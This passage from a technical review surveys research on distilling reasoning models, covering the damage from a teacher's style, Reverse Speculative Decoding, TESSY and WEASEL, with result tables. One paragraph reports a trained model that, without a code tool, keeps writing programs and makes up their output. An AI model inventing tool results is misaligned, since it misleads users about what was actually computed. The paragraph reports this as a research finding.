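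On this account, text that doesn't change the model's style should do little harm. The number lists fit this account because they contain no reasoning to imitate. An experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without a separate reasoning trace, also fits. The models were trained on another model's answers with reasoning off, then tested with reasoning on. The damage was smaller, as one would expect if the models solve mathematics problems mostly in the trace, which was not part of the training.

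Training on answers alone may also cause the student to stop writing reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers contained explanations but no separate trace. In several settings, the share of responses with a complete trace fell sharply, but accuracy stayed high on the responses that still had one. Leaving the missing trace out of the loss, so that training did not reward omitting it, prevented much of the decline.

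A model can score poorly on a test because it reasons badly or because it has stopped reasoning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) separated the two by opening the reasoning block for the model. After twenty updates on human-written chat instructions at a high learning rate, none of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen models checked opened the block unprompted, and each solved about a third of the competition problems or fewer. When the block was opened for them, most solved about 95%, the same as before the training. The human-written text had therefore stopped the models from starting to reason but had barely affected how well most of them could reason.

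The LessWrong experimenters tried to restore the reasoning of Qwen students that had learned from Llama-8B by beginning each solution with some text the same student had written before that training. The opening of a good solution helps almost any model because part of the work is already done, so they gave the same openings to Llama models for comparison. The damaged Qwen students improved much faster than the Llama models.

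They also tried to stop the students from learning the teacher's voice at all, with a method called inoculation prompting. If a prompt during training already calls for that voice, training should change the student's weights less, and the student should return to its own voice once the prompt is gone. This partly protected Qwen-235B and DeepSeek, but did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. A fake version of the prompt, without the teacher's answers in it, never helped, which shows that adding an unusual prompt is not enough by itself.

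The experimenters consider each of these pieces of evidence weak alone but compelling in combination. Together they do make a good case that the student keeps the ability and that the teacher's style prevents the student from using it. They are weaker evidence about which part of the style does the harm. LaTeX may be incidental, and the experimenters' definition of style is broad. It covers phrasing, step size, checks and much else, and could include simply writing less before answering. None of the tests changes one of these habits while keeping the others fixed.

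### How shallow the damage is

The experimenters say their strongest evidence is that the damage is easy to reverse. They took students that had learned from Llama-8B and briefly trained them on chat replies the same students had written beforehand. The replies were unrelated to the mathematics tests, but training on them usually restored most or all of the lost performance quickly. A small set of everyday replies cannot teach a model to solve Olympiad problems, so the students must have kept the ability, and the damage is shallow in that sense.

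The result is less decisive about style, because training a student on its old replies pulls its behaviour back toward what it was before, which would help under several explanations. A control by de la Fuente and Conmy at least rules out that any further chat training would be enough. They mixed 2,956 replies to general prompts into the Claude Opus data from the start. Qwen3-32B scored 71.7% on GPQA-Diamond when it had written those replies itself, and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet had written them for the same prompts. They ran this comparison only once, but the gap is very large.

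Sheikh's experiments also support the claim that the damage is shallow. Sheikh had trained one of the Qwen models on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each. After the twenty updates on chat instructions, this model solved only 59.3% of the problems even with its reasoning block open, compared with 94.7% for a model that had seen many more solutions once each. A single update on solutions to new problems brought it back to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on the base model's replies to chat prompts, which contained reasoning but almost no mathematics, did just as well.

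Both groups relied mainly on LoRA, which leaves the original weights intact, so some recovery was always possible. The LessWrong experimenters therefore repeated the recovery test with full fine-tuning, which could have permanently overwritten the ability. Qwen recovered all of its performance, but Llama-70B, the student that had declined in both modes, did not fully recover.

Two other attempts at recovery gave less clear results. One was to let the student try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times and count it as solved if any attempt was right (pass@N). With more attempts, the gap between Qwen-30B before and after training on Llama-8B's answers narrowed but never closed.

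The gap between a student's success rates before and after training is almost guaranteed to narrow somewhat when it gets many attempts at each problem. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose training cuts p from 30% to 10%. The gap is 20 points on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the student is nearly certain to succeed at least once in either case. If p falls to 1%, the student has only a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. A narrowing gap therefore shows that the student can still occasionally find many of the solutions, but not that its ability is intact.

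The other attempt to restore performance was reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems. It often worked, but not consistently, and the experimenters suspect that better settings would have recovered more. Training on a student's own earlier replies was simpler and more reliable.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

If another model's style causes the harm, fine-tuning a student on its own text should be safe, even if the student would not normally write that text. Fine-tuning students on their own pirate-style answers did little harm, which supports this explanation. The students' own ordinary answers served as a further comparison.

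De la Fuente and Conmy tested this more closely by changing the writer while keeping the content roughly the same. GPT-4.1 answered two sets of questions, one asking for everyday advice and the other about the assistant itself. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, then rewrote the answers, and a separate copy of the student trained on each version. The original student scored about 73% on GPQA-Diamond. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% and 69% for the two sets. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, it scored between 57% and 60%.

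A larger relative of the student, Qwen3.6-27B, also rewrote the answers. Its versions did no more harm than the student's own (68% and 69%). The results followed the order of the text's surprisal under the student. The harm therefore seems to depend on how far the text is from the student's habits, and authorship is only a rough guide to that distance.

Their results only partly match the LessWrong study's. On a set of 400 mathematics problems, training lowered the student's score by about the same amount whichever model had done the rewriting, whereas the LessWrong students' scores fell most in mathematics. Part of the loss on GPQA-Diamond came from responses that never reached a final answer. In the experiment with Claude Opus's answers, Qwen3-32B gave a readable answer to about 71% of questions after full fine-tuning, compared with 98% before. It also did worse than the original model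 on the questions it finished.

Training a student on its own text can also sharply lower its math scores. For *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write two sets of 800 correct solutions. The model was given only the problem for the first set, and both the problem and a correct solution for the second. Training on the first set lowered its MATH-500 score from 92.2 to 90.9. Training on the second lowered that score to 65.5 and its AIME 2024 score from 54.8 to 20.2.

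The same model wrote both sets, and every answer was right. But the aided solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens, against 12,000 for the others, and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues argue that a model with the solution in front of it has no need to voice doubts or explore alternatives, so training on such text teaches a model to proceed as if it already knew the answer. Because the lengths differ so much, this comparison can't separate the effect of the missing doubts from that of the missing work. Either way, the pirate text was harmless because the pirate prompt changed how the student talked without giving it any help that would be absent in the test.

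Fine-tuning a model on its own unaided text can also make it worse. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own replies to general chat prompts, which lowered its IFEval score at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that this may happen because each batch of samples differs slightly, by chance, from the model's full distribution. The first update changes the model a little, so the remaining samples come from an outdated version of it, and the mismatch grows with further training.

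Learning rate may also account for some of the damage that researchers attribute to the text. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. In Sheikh's experiments, the learning rate of the later training largely determined how far the repeatedly trained model's performance fell. The LessWrong study does not isolate the effect of learning rate, so a lower one might have produced smaller drops. But learning rate alone would less easily explain why the damage appeared with one label in the system prompt and not with the other.

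## A small student that accepts or rejects its teacher's tokens

If a small share of improbable tokens causes much of the damage, a developer could try keeping those tokens out of the traces. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) describes a way to do this while the teacher is still writing. The method, Reverse Speculative Decoding (RSD), reverses the roles in speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a large model in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. In RSD, the large teacher proposes each token, and the small student's probabilities determine whether it stays.

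### How the two models write a trace

Both models receive the same problem and the same text so far, and they must share a tokenizer. Each new token then takes up to three steps:

1. The teacher samples a token from its own distribution.
2. If the student gives that token a probability at or above a fixed threshold, the token goes into the trace.
3. Otherwise, the student samples a token from its own distribution, and that one goes in instead.

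In an invented example, the threshold is 1% and the trace so far ends with "So the sum is 400." The teacher proposes "Wait". The student assigns it a probability of 6%, so it stays, although the student assigns "Therefore" a higher probability. The comma that follows is also accepted. The teacher then proposes "sanity", the start of "sanity check", but the student gives that token a probability of only 0.4%. It is rejected, and the student samples "let" in its place. The teacher continues from "Wait, let" and proposes "me". The sum still gets checked, but in words the student might have used.

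P is the teacher's distribution, Q is the student's, and r is the probability that the teacher's proposal falls below the threshold. A token v above the threshold enters the trace with probability P(v) + r·Q(v), and a token below it with probability r·Q(v). So a below-threshold token with a student probability of 0.4% can appear at most 0.4% of the time, however high its probability under the teacher. A few such tokens still get in because step 3 doesn't check the student's own samples.

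The rule ignores a token's rank, which Yang and colleagues found to matter. It therefore rejects ordinary sentence openings whose probability falls below 1%, along with tokens that are foreign to the student.

For each problem, the two models write up to 16 traces, and the researchers add one with the right answer to the training set. If all the traces fail, they keep only the first 128 tokens of a failed one, so that the student at least practises starting on the problem.

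### Results for Qwen3-0.6B

The student was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that already writes long reasoning traces. The teacher, s1.1-7B, is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The problems came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard questions in mathematics, science and logic for which R1 traces already existed. Kim, Seo and Lee trained a separate copy of the student on each set of traces for 15 epochs and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond.

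In the table below, the last column leaves out GPQA-Diamond and is calculated from the published scores.

| Who wrote the traces | Complete traces | Tokens replaced | Tokens below 1% | Average of four tests | Without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | – | – | 25.95 | 26.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | – | 6.70% | 20.64 | 23.22 |
| 7B teacher alone | 234 | – | 2.98% | 20.34 | 23.02 |
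| Student alone | 122 | – | 0.00% | 25.80 | 27.08 |
| Student proposes, teacher checks | 184 | 0.68% | 0.72% | 20.88 | 26.45 |
| RSD, 10% threshold | 161 | 2.71% | 0.06% | 26.41 | 26.93 |
| RSD, 3% threshold | 171 | 1.28% | 0.04% | 26.39 | 27.11 |
| RSD, 1% threshold | 180 | 0.64% | 0.09% | 27.21 | 27.36 |
| RSD, 0.3% threshold | 177 | 0.35% | 2.02% | 24.45 | 24.91 |

R1's traces lowered the student's average by 5.3 points, and the traces co-written at the 1% threshold raised it by 1.3. The paper reports these in relative terms, as a 20.5% drop and a 4.9% gain, which makes them sound much larger.

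About one token in 15 of R1's traces has a probability below 1% under the student, compared with about one in 1,100 (0.09%) in the co-written traces. The 7B teacher's own traces, at 2.98%, are a fairer comparison because R1 had no part in the co-writing. The two models reduced that share to 0.09% by replacing only 0.64% of tokens, or about 27 in an average trace of 4,266. Each replacement probably also makes the teacher's next proposals more likely to pass, since the teacher continues from a phrase more typical of the student.

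Many of the improbable tokens were connectives and transitions, which change the direction of an argument. The researchers had started from the idea that a small model needs smaller logical steps, but the filtered traces didn't have smaller steps. One problem is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20!. Both R1's trace and the co-written one assign each of the eight primes up to 20 wholly to the numerator or the denominator, count 256 ways, and halve that to get 128. The traces differ only in their wording, which is easier for the student to predict in the co-written one.

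### Are the improbable tokens to blame?

The share of tokens with probability below 1% predicts the four-test average rather loosely, though Kim, Seo and Lee call it the strongest predictor of failure. The 7B teacher's traces have less than half R1's share of these tokens and do just as much harm. The traces that the student proposed and the teacher checked have a share of 0.72%, but the student trained on them scored well below the one trained on traces with a share of 2.02%.

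Most of this looseness comes from GPQA-Diamond. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the untrained student scored 24.75%. It scored 12.88% after training on R1's traces and 4.17% after training on the teacher-checked traces. Scores that far below chance come from not answering, since being bad at science is unlikely to make a model do so much worse than guessing. The researchers confirm that the student trained on teacher-checked traces often ran out of tokens before finishing, so for a model this small, the test mainly measures whether it finishes.

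Without GPQA, the predictor looks better. All three sets with a share above 2% lowered the student's score, and none of the sets below 1% did. But RSD's benefit also shrinks, to 1.0 point, and the student trained on its own unaided traces comes within 0.3 points of the best RSD result.

A gain this small could easily be noise. On MATH500, which the student attempted once, it solved only four more of the 500 problems. The two AIME tests have 30 problems each, and making 64 attempts per problem steadies the scores but doesn't make such a small set representative. The evidence that R1's traces harm the student is stronger, since it solved 36 fewer MATH500 problems after training on them.

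The training sets also differ in other ways. R1's set has 1,000 complete traces, many for problems that the 7B teacher could not solve. The best RSD set has 180 complete traces, all for problems the teacher could solve, and 820 short openings that make up only about 12% of the tokens. So the student trained on R1's traces saw far more long text about much harder problems. The RSD example printed in the paper also begins with a longer system prompt that specifies the answer format, while the matching R1 example has no such instruction.

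The unfiltered traces came from the same 7B teacher as the RSD traces and covered the 234 problems from which the RSD problems were drawn, but they still did as much harm as R1's. So neither R1's size nor the hardest problems can fully explain the harm.

Even so, these results can't isolate the effect of the tokens below 1% probability, because filtering changes the whole text. Average perplexity under the student also fell, from 2.36 for R1's traces to 1.62 for the co-written ones, and would have predicted much the same outcome, although it correlated only weakly with the damage from chat answers. A cleaner test would train on the same R1 traces with and without the improbable tokens in the loss. De la Fuente and Conmy did this with Claude's answers and recovered part of the lost score, which supports the explanation in a different setting.

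The row for the 0.3% threshold is the main evidence that slightly weaker filtering is harmful, but it is also somewhat suspect. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.3% reduced the share of rejected proposals from 0.64% to 0.35%, so only about 0.3% of proposals should fall between the two thresholds. Yet the share of tokens below 1% rose from 0.09% to 2.02%. The numbers need not match exactly, because the traces diverge once a different token goes in, but the paper does not explain so large a jump.

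To test what the teacher adds, the researchers gave the student alone as much computing power as RSD had used, enough for 203 attempts at each problem instead of 16. The student solved 189 problems, more than RSD had, but training on those solutions left its average almost unchanged at 25.94. Training on traces with no improbable tokens is safe for this student, but on this evidence it improves the student very little.

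Repeating the procedure did not help either. The researchers ran three rounds, each time using the newly trained student to filter the next set of traces, and the average fell to 23.70. They suspect each round narrows the student's habits further.

### Traces made for one student

If RSD simply made reasoning easier to follow, its traces should also help other small models. Kim, Seo and Lee fine-tuned six other students on the traces made with Qwen3-0.6B. For two of these students, they also made new traces, with the student itself accepting or rejecting the teacher's tokens.

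| Student | Before training | R1's traces | Traces made with Qwen3-0.6B | Traces made with this student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.29 | 34.67 | 34.84 | 41.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.11 | 44.95 | 42.02 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.50 | 5.02 | 7.71 | 8.59 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.46 | 3.93 | 5.21 | – |
| Phi-4-Mini | 18.66 | 19.25 | 21.48 | – |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 40.95 | 37.23 | 33.39 | – |

Five of the six ended below their starting scores. The sixth, Phi-4-Mini, gained 2.8 points from the traces, more than twice what Qwen3-0.6B itself had gained, although the paper says that the traces consistently failed to transfer.

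Qwen3-1.7B is the best comparison because both of its RSD sets had the same teacher. It scored seven points higher when trained on traces made for it than on traces made for Qwen3-0.6B. This difference is much larger than any effect RSD had on Qwen3-0.6B, and it suggests that a token's probability under one model is a poor predictor of its probability under another, even within a family. Trace quality may also have contributed, since the smaller model wrote the replacement tokens in one set and the larger model in the other.

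Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, found a milder version of the same effect. They made one set of coding traces jointly with Qwen3-8B and another with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then trained each student on the other's set. Each did worse than with its own traces on OJBench, a set of programming-contest problems, by 1.9 and 2.8 points. Qwen3-8B still finished well above its starting score, so a mismatch can reduce the benefit of the traces without making them harmful.

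A developer who uses RSD has to generate a separate set of traces for each new student, and each token requires running both models. As a compromise that takes less compute, *TraceForge* (2026) uses a generator that learns from the student's model family and writes a trace in that family's style to go with the teacher's answer. The results for Qwen3-1.7B give reason to doubt that models in the same family are always similar enough for this to work.

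RSD had another limit with Llama-3.2-1B, which gained only 0.09 points even with traces made for it by a different teacher from the Llama family. Those traces averaged 1,081 tokens, a quarter of the length of Qwen3-0.6B's, because Llama tends to answer briefly and the filter preserves the student's style. DeepSeek's students gained a great deal from learning a long-winded style that they probably didn't have before, much of which RSD would have filtered out.

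### Keeping some of the improbable tokens

The 2026 follow-ups change the method instead of repeating the experiment. *Hint Tuning* (2026) supports the negative half of the result, since its students learned markedly more from their own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. But two newer methods for mixing teacher and student text work well even though they deliberately keep tokens that RSD would reject.

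In *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw each token from a weighted average of the two distributions, (1 − γ)Q + γP, where γ is the teacher's weight. Suppose γ is 0.1 and a token has a probability of 80% under the teacher and 0.4% under the student. The mixture gives it a probability of 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 8.4%, whereas under RSD it would appear at most 0.4% of the time. The student therefore sees the teacher's unfamiliar choices regularly, but mostly in text close to its own.

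Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 8.8 on four mathematics tests before training. Its average was 15.2 after ordinary SFT on traces from its teacher, Qwen3-4B, 27.8 after on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token, and 38.5 with the mixture. A teacher weight of 0.1 worked best, and performance generally declined as the weight rose further.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, let the student write until it chooses a token outside the teacher's 16 most likely. The teacher replaces that token and keeps writing until it produces one among the student's own top 16, and then the student resumes. When a teacher token is unlikely under the student, the teacher therefore continues writing, whereas in RSD the student would replace the token. With Qwen3-30B-A3B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this method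 averaged 30.6 on six mathematics tests, compared with 27.3 for on-policy distillation and 28.8 for *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the method behind the teacher-checked traces in the first table.

Neither paper tested RSD, and two differences from it may matter. Their text changes as the student learns, while RSD's traces are fixed before training. Most of their students were also base models, which have fewer established reasoning habits to disrupt. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) comes closer to RSD's setting because it can also use a mixture of teacher and student to write a fixed set of traces for SFT. Still, a student can evidently learn from tokens it would rarely have chosen. The harm in the RSD experiments may depend on how many such tokens there are and how foreign the surrounding text is. If so, a strict 1% cut-off also removes some tokens the student could have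 learned from.

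## GPT-OSS teaching Qwen3-8B to code: style separated from substance

A probability threshold discards good new ideas as readily as unfamiliar phrasing, because the student assigns low probability to both. Huang and colleagues instead divide the text by function. The teacher writes the parts of a trace that solve the problem, and the student writes the parts that connect them. Their main teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces also made Motif's coding model worse, and their main student was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason.

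### A student with a settled style

Unlike a base model, which has few reasoning habits to lose, Qwen3-8B already has its own style. It tends to open with "Okay, let's see" and reason in the first person, whereas GPT-OSS opens with "We need to solve" and goes straight to the constraints. Huang and colleagues argue that training on GPT-OSS traces forces Qwen3-8B to give up a style that already works for it, which interferes with learning anything else.

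On OJBench, a set of programming-contest problems, training on the same GPT-OSS traces raised the score of Qwen3-8B's base version but lowered Qwen3-8B's own score from 18.75 to 8.73. The published differences imply that the base version scored about 7.3 after training, so Qwen3-8B ended up hardly better than a model that had started with no reasoning training.

A student may also pick up the teacher's habits without its ability. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-35B, another student that could already reason, each with a different teacher. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7 compared with 22.8 for the best student. The weakest student's traces became about as long as Kimi-K3's, but its answers were not as good as Kimi-K3's.

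### Capability tokens and style tokens

The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so its terms can go into two groups:

L = L(capability) + L(style)

Capability tokens, such as code and numbers, help solve the task. Style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", carry tone or link one step to the next. Huang and colleagues treat style tokens as irrelevant to the task. They want training data in which each capability token comes from the teacher's distribution P and each style token from the student's distribution Q.

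Following a prompt, GPT-OSS read 100,000 excerpts of each model's reasoning and marked every phrase that was "transitional, filler, or tone-setting". This is a judgement about language, and nobody checked whether the marked phrases affect the answer.

Some stylistic words probably do affect a model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using reinforcement learning that penalized ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". Its responses became shorter and its scores fell. Evidently, writing "wait" can start a check that catches a mistake. This isn't a reason to avoid leaving such words to the student, which then keeps its own habits of checking.

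### How TESSY writes a trace

The method is called TESSY, for Teacher–Student Cooperation Data Synthesis. One of Huang and colleagues' problems shows how it works. In the game Fizz Buzz, players count upward, replacing multiples of a with "Fizz", multiples of b with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The program receives a transcript of a game and must find a and b. Suppose the transcript is 1, Fizz, Buzz, Fizz, 5, FizzBuzz. (This transcript and the wording below are invented.)

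The student always goes first and drafts 20 tokens, perhaps "Okay, let's see. The Fizz entries are at 2, 4 and 6, so maybe". A small model called a boundary predictor, trained on the marked excerpts, labels each token as style or capability. The first capability token is "The", so TESSY keeps "Okay, let's see." and discards the rest.

When TESSY cuts a draft, the other model continues from that point. For example, the teacher drafts "a must divide 2, 4 and 6, so take a = gcd(2, 4, 6) = 2. Next we". A second predictor, trained on the teacher's text, labels "Next" as the start of the style tokens, so TESSY cuts the draft there. The student continues with "But what about b?", and the teacher then computes b = gcd(3, 6) = 3. If a draft contains only the kind of token its model is supposed to write, TESSY keeps all of it and the same model drafts 20 more tokens.

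When the reasoning ends, the student writes the whole final answer. Qwen3-8B's answers give an approach, the code and an explanation. GPT-OSS's answers read more like a short paper, with lemmas, a correctness proof and a running-time analysis.

GPT-OSS wrote about 78% of the tokens in these traces, and TESSY keeps its capability tokens however improbable they are under the student.

### Results on programming problems

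Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each version of the responses, using 80,000 prompts drawn from 37,000 programming questions. They also tested the students on mathematics, although the training data contained only code.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 55.09 | 25.35 | 18.75 | 69.17 |
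| Student; teacher picks the best of five | 54.55 | 26.06 | 18.32 | 66.77 |
| Student, shown the teacher's answer | 51.50 | 19.26 | 14.22 | 62.29 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.33 | 21.39 | 14.01 | 64.48 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.90 | 24.36 | 12.50 | 69.06 |
| Teacher | 41.32 | 22.10 | 8.73 | 66.46 |
| TESSY | 62.87 | 36.69 | 25.43 | 70.10 |

TESSY's gains are large, while no other method improved coding by more than a point on any test. The teacher's own traces hurt coding, the subject of the training, much more than mathematics. Either the student didn't carry GPT-OSS's style over to mathematics, or the style hurt it less there.

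The final answer is a small part of the text, but it matters a great deal. In a further experiment, GPT-OSS wrote the final answers after TESSY reasoning. Set beside the results above, the OJBench scores are:

| | Teacher's answer | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reasoning | 8.73 | 12.50 |
| TESSY reasoning | 11.85 | 25.43 |

Either change alone adds three or four points, while both together add almost 17. The pattern is the same on LiveCodeBench-Pro. A fairly short stretch of GPT-OSS's style seems to be enough to remove most of the benefit, since if harm simply grew with the number of foreign style tokens, the combined gain would be roughly the sum of the separate gains. The final answer also contains the program that the tests grade, so its tokens may matter more than the reasoning tokens.

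Giving GPT-OSS a sample response from Qwen3-8B and telling it to match the style did not work either. Its final answers closely resembled Qwen3-8B's, but training the student on the results still damaged it severely. Huang and colleagues suspect that prompting does little to control the style of long reasoning.

TESSY's traces had two other advantages. They averaged about 7,600 tokens shorter than GPT-OSS's, and the tests limited reasoning to 40,000 tokens, so a student trained to reason at GPT-OSS's length was more likely to reach the limit before finishing. TESSY's traces were probably also correct more often. On OJBench, the TESSY pairing itself scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS when both had a 40,000-token limit, and GPT-OSS overtook it only with a 64,000-token limit.

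The science and mathematics experiments remove the second advantage, accuracy, because the researchers kept only traces with correct answers. Qwen3-8B scored 60.16 on GPQA-Diamond before training. After training on 3,000 science questions, it scored 62.88 with TESSY and 55.05 with GPT-OSS's traces. Qwen3-8B already did better than GPT-OSS on the mathematics training questions, so for mathematics the researchers used a weaker student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With that student, TESSY led by up to 4.3 points on AIME 2025. Accuracy therefore can't account for the whole difference, though length might still account for some of it.

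### Other teachers and students

TESSY beat the teacher's own traces by about 1 point with Qwen3-235B as the teacher, 3.5 points with DeepSeek-R1 and nearly 17 with GPT-OSS. Huang and colleagues link these differences to stylistic distance, but their measurements only partly support the link. On a scale of vocabulary similarity where 1 means identical, Qwen3-235B, from the same family as Qwen3-8B, was the closest to it at 0.899, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS were nearly tied at 0.846 and 0.849. Word choice therefore can't explain why GPT-OSS did so much more harm than DeepSeek-R1.

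The effect also depends on the student. Training on GPT-OSS's traces alone slightly improved Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger student. It also raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 17.56 to 24.22 on LiveCodeBench-Pro, close to the 26.20 it reached with TESSY. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B suffers more because its earlier training was more thorough. That fits the idea of a settled style, but the Llama student was also a much weaker programmer and had more to gain from any competent teacher.

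GPT-OSS can also teach a Qwen3 reasoning model a new method, but the model may then use it where it doesn't work. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on traces in which GPT-OSS ran short pieces of code while solving mathematics problems. With a code tool available, the model's score on HMMT, a competition test, rose from 58.3 to 75.0. Without the tool, its score on another test, BeyondAIME, fell from 54.3 to 34.1. It kept writing programs and made up their output, and 44% of its responses hit the length limit. Adding text-only traces to the training data brought the BeyondAIME score back up to 49.0.

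### When the student's own text does harm

In the third row of the results table, the student lost 4.5 points on OJBench and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. Style can't easily explain these losses, because the student wrote all of the training text itself after seeing the teacher's answer. When the student wrote without help and the teacher only picked the best of five attempts, its coding scores barely changed.

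Kim and colleagues attribute such losses to the model expressing less doubt, but the size of that drop depends on how much of the solution the model sees. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used 182.5 uncertainty words per response without help, 159.8 when it saw only the written-up solution, and 8.8 when it also saw the reasoning. If Huang and colleagues' reference answers left out the teacher's reasoning, the drop in expressed doubt may explain only part of the loss.

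The result for student reasoning with teacher answers is harder to explain. The student wrote most of this text, yet training on it led to the lowest score on LiveCodeBench-V5, 35.33, compared with 47.90 for teacher reasoning with student answers. Huang and colleagues say that scores generally drop more as the teacher contributes more. That describes OJBench reasonably well, but on LiveCodeBench-V5 even text written entirely by the teacher led to a higher score than this combination.

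One possible reason is that the answers did not follow from the reasoning. If Qwen3-8B's reasoning ends in a bad plan, GPT-OSS can still write a good program after it. A student trained on such pairs learns to write answers that its reasoning does not support, and at test time it has no stronger model to write the program. Comparing the plans with the programs in the training data would show how often this happened. GPT-OSS's unfamiliar answer format might also have contributed.

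### Nine epochs at one learning rate

Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine epochs, or passes over the data, to rule out too little training as the cause of the other methods' poor results. TESSY's student got worse at first, returned to its starting level by the third epoch, and peaked on OJBench in the eighth, so a one-epoch experiment could have made TESSY look harmful. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on GPT-OSS's tool-using traces.

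Repetition does not seem to be the main cause of the damage. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of updates fixed and found that base models learned more from a small set of traces repeated many times. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored 30.6 on AIME 2024 after 16 passes over 3,200 traces, against 12.3 after one pass over 51,200. In one of Sheikh's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B-Base trained for about eight passes on a set of GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces and solved 95.0% of the test problems afterwards, about the same as before. But that training lasted only 140 updates, whereas nine epochs of 80,000 traces in batches of 128 take about 5,600.

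The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a more serious possibility. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and measured how much it forgot elsewhere. The settings with the best balance gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost 1.4 on other tasks. Those with the highest chemistry score gained only 2.2 points more and lost another 7.1 on other tasks. Lower learning rates and smaller batches reduced forgetting. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the forgetting began early. On bar-exam questions, however, well-tuned SFT still lost 9.9 points on other tasks, compared with 5.4 for a method that trains on the student's own text.

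Unfamiliar text and a high learning rate can also combine to increase forgetting. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the forgetting in a single update is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. If foreign phrasing doubles the loss, this limit rises by about 41%, and lowering the learning rate by about 29% cancels the increase. Huang and colleagues measured a lower loss on TESSY's traces than on GPT-OSS's.

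The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, so a lower one might have let Qwen3-8B learn from GPT-OSS directly. However, the parallel with forgetting is loose, because Joshi and colleagues measured drops in performance on tasks outside the training data, while Qwen3-8B got worse at the task it was being trained on.

### The expert's actions with the student's reasoning

TESSY divides the reasoning between two models. A simpler method keeps only the expert's decisions and has the student write all the reasoning. *WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this for web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Its training data recorded an expert's action at each step, along with reasoning that a different model had written.

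For each step, Qwen3-8B saw the goal, the history, part of the page and the expert's action. The prompt told it to treat the action as not yet taken and to explain why it should come next. The student then trained on its own explanation followed by the expert's action. The method also selects a few steps from each recording, favouring those that are relevant to the goal and different from one another. An ablation on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, separates the two ideas:

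| Training steps | Other model's reasoning | Student's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| Selected | 17.0 | 21.2 |

The untrained student scored 16.4, so training on another model's reasoning achieved almost nothing, whether the steps were random or selected. Training on the student's own reasoning added 1.7 points with random steps and 4.2 with selected ones. These differences are small, and the student's explanations were longer on average than the ones they replaced, which may have helped.

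*TraceForge* applies the same idea to coding answers. With Claude Fable 5's answers held fixed, reasoning in the style of the student's model family raised a base model's scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points on two coding tests. The paper reports only one run for each result, and its author promotes a related data service.

Weasel's student is shown the right action before explaining it, much as Huang and colleagues' student was shown the teacher's answer, yet Weasel's student improved. A single click reveals far less than a finished program. Weasel also trained Qwen3-8B for only two epochs, with LoRA and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one-fiftieth of Huang and colleagues'. But its explanations justify a choice that someone else had already made. The higher success rate shows that they are useful to train on, but not whether the student's later reasoning leads to its actions.

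## Letting the student write and the teacher grade: on-policy distillation

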